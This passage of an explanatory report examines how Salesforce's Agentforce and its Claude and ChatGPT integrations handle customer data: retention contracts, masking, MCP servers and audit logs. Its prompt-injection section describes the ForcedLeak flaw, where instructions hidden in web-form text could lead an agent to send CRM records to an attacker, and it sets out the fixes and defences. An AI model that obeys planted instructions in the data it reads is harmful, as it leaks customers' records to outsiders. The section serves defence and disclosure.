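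Salesforce says it has such an agreement, so the requests it sends to OpenAI should have been exempt. However, OpenAI did not mention Salesforce, and an outsider can't confirm which version of the service Salesforce used. The statement about exemptions is OpenAI's own, but it is better evidence than a marketing page because OpenAI made it during a lawsuit in which the publishers had good reason to challenge a false claim about what data existed.

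The case also shows that a promise never to store data protects more than a promise to delete it after 30 days, because a supplier that keeps data for 30 days still has some to hand over when a court order arrives. However, a court could conceivably order a supplier that stores nothing to start recording.

*Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve new data as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving logs from accounts linked to web domains the publishers had identified. An American company that used the API without a zero-retention agreement in the summer of 2025 may therefore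 still have prompts in OpenAI's locked storage.

Salesforce's zero-retention agreement doesn't cover requests made through a customer's own OpenAI account. In its privacy FAQ, Salesforce classes the supplier of a customer's own model as a "Non-SFDC Application", meaning an outside product rather than one of Salesforce's sub-processors. *AI Features and Data Usage*, published by Salesforce's subsidiary MuleSoft, confirms that the supplier's terms then govern how it processes the data. These requests still pass through the Trust Layer, but that doesn't extend the contractual protection to them. A customer that wants zero retention on its own account has to agree it with the supplier and should get the terms in writing.

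### One patient's name, sent three ways

Suppose a hospital's agent receives this request: "Move Ana Silva's heart scan to Friday and write to her." The table shows what protects the request on each of the three hosting routes. "Enforced" means software applies the protection, and "contractual" means it depends on an agreement.

| Protection | Claude inside the trust boundary | GPT in the shared trust zone | Model on the hospital's own account |
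|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on which records enter the prompt | Enforced, using the hospital's permissions | Enforced, using the hospital's permissions | Enforced, using the hospital's permissions |
| A placeholder instead of the patient's name | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Encryption on the way to the model | Enforced | Enforced | Enforced |
| Request stays within Salesforce's network | Enforced | Absent | Absent |
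| No retention or training by whoever runs the model | Contractual: Amazon and Salesforce | Contractual: OpenAI or Microsoft and Salesforce | Customer's responsibility |
| Toxicity score for the answer | Enforced | Enforced | Enforced |
| Audit log | Enforced once the hospital sets it up | Enforced once the hospital sets it up | Enforced once the hospital sets it up |
| Permission to submit health information | Contractual | Contractual | Contractual with Salesforce; customer's responsibility with the supplier |

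The hospital has to settle the question in the last row before it sends anything. Under its 2026 security terms, Salesforce bars healthcare providers from submitting personal health information to Agentforce unless their contract expressly permits it. A hospital without that permission can't use any of the three routes for this request, whatever security certificates Salesforce holds.

The hospital's own model can write the letter but not run the agent. Before it writes anything, the Salesforce-managed model running the agent has probably read Ana Silva's name and the reason for her appointment. If the hospital connected its own model to keep patient details away from OpenAI, it also needs to choose Claude for the agent. The table lists masking as "absent" for the hospital's model, following Salesforce's rule of thumb for agents, but the Trust Layer can mask prompts to a customer's own model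 elsewhere, so the hospital should also test masking on the custom action.

### Instructions hidden in incoming data

Most of these protections cover data on its way to a model and afterwards. They do much less against an outsider who tricks the agent into giving records away. Agents read text from strangers, such as emails and website forms. An attacker can hide instructions in that text, and the model may follow them as if they came from the company. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

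Noma Security, an AI security company, found a flaw in Agentforce and disclosed it in September 2025 as ForcedLeak. It rated the flaw's severity 9.4 out of 10. According to The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025), the flaw affected organisations that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead, which turns website enquiries into sales records. SC Media reported that the data at risk included email addresses, information about deals in progress and historical records.

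Noma had told Salesforce about the flaw on 28 July. Salesforce Ben reported that Salesforce began enforcing a list of trusted web addresses for Agentforce on 8 September, so that agents could no longer send data to unapproved addresses. Salesforce also secured an expired web domain that attackers could have used, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*.

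The agent had permission to read the records, and the danger was where it could send them afterwards. Choosing a different model host would not have solved that problem. A supplier's promise to delete prompts does not protect data that has already gone to an attacker, and an audit log can at best show what happened.

Salesforce's fix blocked a route for data to leave without teaching the model to recognise malicious instructions. According to Dataconomy, Noma's Alon Tron said that the patches were effective but the underlying problem remained difficult, and that Salesforce was working on better prompt filtering. In 2026 PromptArmor said Salesforce's web app removed untrusted links from agents' answers, which it considered a powerful defence against only some of the risk. Agents can also do harm through the actions they are allowed to take, so PromptArmor recommends other defences against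 that, such as requiring human approval.

Salesforce also offers a setting that detects prompt injection, but PromptArmor found that it was still in beta and that, under the beta terms, Salesforce "appears to train AI on customer data" when the setting is on. A company should read those terms before using the setting, since it could improve security but reduce privacy. A company can reduce the risk of prompt injection without giving up privacy by giving any agent that reads public forms access to very few records, and by having a person approve messages before the agent sends them outside the company.

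## Working with Salesforce data from inside Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini

In Agentforce and Prompt Builder, Salesforce sends a prompt to an outside model and gets text back. Salesforce also promotes the opposite arrangement, in which an employee works in an assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT and the assistant fetches data from Salesforce. It announced this for ChatGPT in October 2025 and expanded it in 2026. Because the conversation takes place in the model maker's product, the employer's own terms with that maker matter much more.

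### How an assistant reaches Salesforce

The connection relies on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for linking AI assistants to outside data and software. An MCP server is a program that gives the assistant a list of tools and the details each one needs. A tool might be "find deals" or "update a record". The model picks a tool and fills in the details, the server runs it, and the result goes back into the conversation. The Atlas Reasoning Engine uses a similar loop, but here the assistant's maker runs the loop instead of Salesforce.

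Salesforce piloted its own MCP servers in spring 2025 and made them generally available on 29 April 2026 to customers on Enterprise Edition and above. *Salesforce Hosted MCP Servers Are Now Generally Available* (Belmont, 2026) said that any assistant that supports MCP could connect and that set-up took less than 30 minutes. Companies could therefore link Claude or ChatGPT to their CRM months before the partnerships below, which mainly added ready-made instructions for particular jobs.

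Salesforce now sells this kind of access under the name AIforce. AIforce's MCP servers, APIs and command-line tools let an outside agent use a company's data and workflows without opening a Salesforce screen.

### Claudeforce

Salesforce and Anthropic announced Claudeforce on 26 August 2026. Its first product is Salesforce in Claude, a plugin for Anthropic's workplace app, Claude Cowork. The plugin has 37 skills, each a set of instructions for a sales task such as preparing for a meeting or checking the health of a deal. During setup, Claude reads the seller's data from Salesforce, Slack and any other connected service, and builds a dashboard of accounts and deals.

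Salesforce says the plugin routes actions through Salesforce's platform so that each company's business rules still apply. For example, if a company requires a manager to approve discounts above 20%, Salesforce should hold a 30% discount for approval whether the seller enters it in Salesforce or asks Claude to do it.

An administrator connects the plugin once for the whole team, with "no per-user setup". Each seller probably still has to sign in, because Salesforce (2026) told developers in June that users must log in individually when they connect to its MCP servers. This restriction is useful because if a team shared one login, a junior seller could see everything available to that account.

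Only pilot customers could use the plugin at launch. It entered beta on 15 September, according to Anthropic's *Salesforce in Claude*.

Claudeforce also covers Slack, where Claude is the default model and users still reach it through Salesforce's product. Claude powers Slackbot, Slack's built-in assistant. Employees can also bring Claude into a group discussion with Claude Tag, which remembers what people have said in a channel and takes on tasks. Salesforce itself estimates that Slackbot brings productivity gains worth 8.1 million hours a year among its own staff.

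### ChatGPTforce

ChatGPTforce, which Salesforce and OpenAI announced on 2 December 2026, covers sales, marketing and revenue operations (such as pricing deals and turning quotes into orders). OpenAI's plugin page lists 60 skills. An employee might ask ChatGPT to draft a quote from the company's price list, or to plan a campaign using the results of the last one. Employees can also work by voice, so a seller could update a deal while leaving a meeting.

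The partnership also connects Salesforce to dots, OpenAI's agents that keep working after a conversation ends. In Salesforce's example, a seller asks a dot to watch important accounts. If a serious support problem comes up before a customer meeting, the dot updates the seller's briefing and sends it through Slack. It is meant to check with the seller when a decision or approval is needed.

The plugin is available in beta, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI and Salesforce Expand Partnership With ChatGPT Workflows* (2026). Access depends on the customer's ChatGPT plan and workspace settings. Voice in Slackbot is due in early 2027, according to Gadgets Magazine's *SALESFORCE AND OPENAI LAUNCH CHATGPTFORCE TO BRING CRM INTO CHATGPT* (2026). If OpenAI's models handle the voice while Claude remains the default, a single Slackbot conversation could use models from both companies.

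There is little evidence of results. The chief information officer of West Monroe, a consulting firm, said in Salesforce's announcement that automated weekly reports saved more than 13,000 hours a year, and that one prompt had "surfaced $24M in live pipeline". Pipeline means deals a company is already pursuing, so the $24 million isn't new business.

ChatGPTforce also lets marketers use Data 360 to tell OpenAI about customers' online and offline purchases, to improve ad targeting in ChatGPT. OpenAI has to use this data for targeting, so a promise not to retain or use it wouldn't make sense here. A company should check that its privacy notice allows this sharing before it sends any data.

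Google's counterpart is Agentforce Sales in Gemini Enterprise, which brings Salesforce's sales tools into Google's AI assistant for companies. The release dates and data terms for Claude and ChatGPT don't apply to it. A company that wants to use it should confirm with Salesforce that its Salesforce edition includes the product, and ask Google how long it keeps the conversations.

### One request, from question to changed record

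Suppose a seller asks Claude, "Which of my deals could slip this quarter?" and then tells it to move one deal's closing date to January. The table shows who holds the data at each step. If the seller used ChatGPT, OpenAI would replace Anthropic in the table.

| Step | Who holds the data | What controls apply |
|---|---|---|
| The seller types the question | Anthropic | The company's terms with Anthropic |
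| Claude calls a Salesforce tool to find the deals | Salesforce | The seller's permissions and the tools the administrator has turned on |
| Salesforce returns the deals and Claude writes an answer | Salesforce holds the records; Anthropic receives a copy of the results | The company's terms with Anthropic cover the copy |
| Claude proposes the change and the seller approves it | Anthropic | Claude's approval step |
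| Salesforce changes the closing date | Salesforce, which also reports the result to Claude | The seller's permissions and the company's business rules and approvals |

A company may have chosen Claude for Agentforce because Claude runs inside the Salesforce trust boundary there. That advantage doesn't apply to this request, because the seller is using Anthropic's own app.

Salesforce permissions are the strongest control in the table. According to Salesforce's *Security Best Practices*, users can't do anything through MCP that they couldn't do in Salesforce itself. If a seller can't see a colleague's accounts, Claude can't fetch them for that seller.

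But permissions don't prevent mistaken changes to records the seller is allowed to edit. If the seller can edit two deals with similar names and Claude picks the wrong one, Salesforce will accept the new date. The main safeguard is then the seller's approval. Anthropic says Claude updates Salesforce only after the seller approves, but other assistants may behave differently. Developers can label a tool as needing confirmation, but Salesforce warns that not every agent will enforce the label.

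A company is safer if it builds the approval for important changes into Salesforce, where it applies no matter which assistant makes the request. A company that sets up the connection itself can also start with Salesforce's read-only server, which lets the assistant answer questions about deals but not change them.

Dots make approval harder because they work while the seller is away. Salesforce says its MCP servers allow "no autonomous operation outside of user context", but this only means that an agent must act under a real user's login. The user doesn't have to be watching. By default, the login token lasts a year. If a dot connects the same way as the plugin and changes a record at 3 a.m., the audit trail will show the seller's name. Administrators can revoke the token or shorten its life.

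An assistant that reads email and Slack messages alongside CRM records may also follow instructions hidden in them. Salesforce's fix for the ForcedLeak flaw applied to Agentforce, so a company has to ask Anthropic and OpenAI what prevents Claude and ChatGPT from sending records to an attacker.

### Masking, retention and the audit log

Salesforce's two security guides for MCP servers don't mention masking or the Trust Layer, and neither does OpenAI's plugin page, so a company should assume that the assistant receives customers' real names. Masking would also be difficult, because Claude and ChatGPT display their answers in their own apps, where Salesforce has no obvious way to restore the names.

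Salesforce said in *The #1 AI CRM Meets ChatGPT* that the Trust Layer handled customers' data in an earlier product, the Agentforce Sales app in ChatGPT, but it did not say whether that included masking or zero retention. The new plugin connects through a new MCP server, so the earlier assurance may not apply to it.

The two partnerships differ on data retention. In *Claudeforce* (2026), Salesforce offers "zero data retention on Sonnet, Opus and Haiku", three of Anthropic's model families. The offer leaves out Fable and Mythos, which Anthropic also lists among its models, so a seller who switches to either may lose the protection. Chat apps usually save conversations so that users can return to them. Customers should ask how zero retention works with saved chats and whether it covers data that Claude collects from email.

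OpenAI's plugin page makes no equivalent promise, so the customer's ChatGPT contract matters more. The New York Times order showed that protection can also depend on the ChatGPT plan. A company should find out which plan its sellers use before it connects the plugin, and stop them from using personal accounts.

Salesforce logs what assistants do through its MCP servers, including which user made each call and which types of record the assistant used. Administrators can separate this activity from the user's ordinary work in Salesforce. Salesforce recommends registering each assistant as a separate client, which makes it easier to tell Claude's activity from ChatGPT's.

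These logs are narrower than the Trust Layer's audit log, which stores the prompt and the model's answer. If a salesperson asks Claude for a customer's weak points and gets a false answer, the MCP log might show that Claude read the account, but Salesforce does not list the question or the answer among the log's contents. The company would have to look for those in Claude, and there may be no record if Anthropic has deleted the conversation under zero retention. A company that must keep records of how staff reach decisions, as many financial firms must, should settle this with Anthropic or OpenAI before it lets staff use either plugin.

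### Who controls the interface

Salesforce argues that its data and rules become more useful when people can reach them from any app. A model without access to a company's records can't identify which deals are in trouble, so better assistants should make those records more valuable. Belmont quoted Parker Harris, Salesforce's co-founder, as asking, "Why should you ever log into Salesforce again?" *Salesforce Dreamforce 2026* (Millward, 2026) reports that Marc Benioff called the change "an interface revolution" and compared it to the moves to the web and mobile phones.

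Critics see more danger for Salesforce. Nuñez (2026), in *Salesforce just put its entire CRM inside Claude*, called the deal "a tacit acknowledgment" that business software may not need its own screens in future. The company that owns the screen can decide what users see first and learn what they ask for. The research firm Frontier warned in *Salesforce and OpenAI Bring Governed CRM Workflows to ChatGPT* (2026) that making ChatGPT the main way into company systems could give another vendor control over how employees find and carry out their work. It also asked how easily a customer could move a workflow to a different assistant.

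OpenAI has already shown interest in that role. On 17 November, two weeks before ChatGPTforce, it launched its own sales product with more than 30 new and expanded partner plugins (*Introducing ChatGPT for Sales*). A seller who starts the day in that product may come to see the CRM as one source of information among many.

Salesforce seems to have the stronger position for now. Because MCP is an open standard, a customer can replace Claude with ChatGPT fairly quickly, but moving years of records and approval rules to another CRM is a long project. Salesforce also earns usage fees when customers reach its data from Claude. The critics' argument is stronger over the longer term, because employees who never open Salesforce would hardly notice if their company switched to a cheaper CRM that worked with the same assistant.

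EconoTimes reported that Salesforce's AI agents and features completed 7.2 billion tasks in the company's latest quarter, up from 4 billion in an earlier period. The total doesn't separate out work that began in Claude or ChatGPT.

Customers also have to consider how dependent they become on each company. Salesforce and Anthropic built the 37 sales skills specifically for Claude, so a team that relies on them may have to rework its routines if it changes assistants. LeMagIT's *Dreamforce 2026* (2026) raises the concern that Salesforce's own ready-made AI interfaces tie customers more closely to Salesforce. Keeping approval rules and calculations in Salesforce, instead of in instructions saved in Claude or ChatGPT, makes it easier to change assistants but harder to leave Salesforce.
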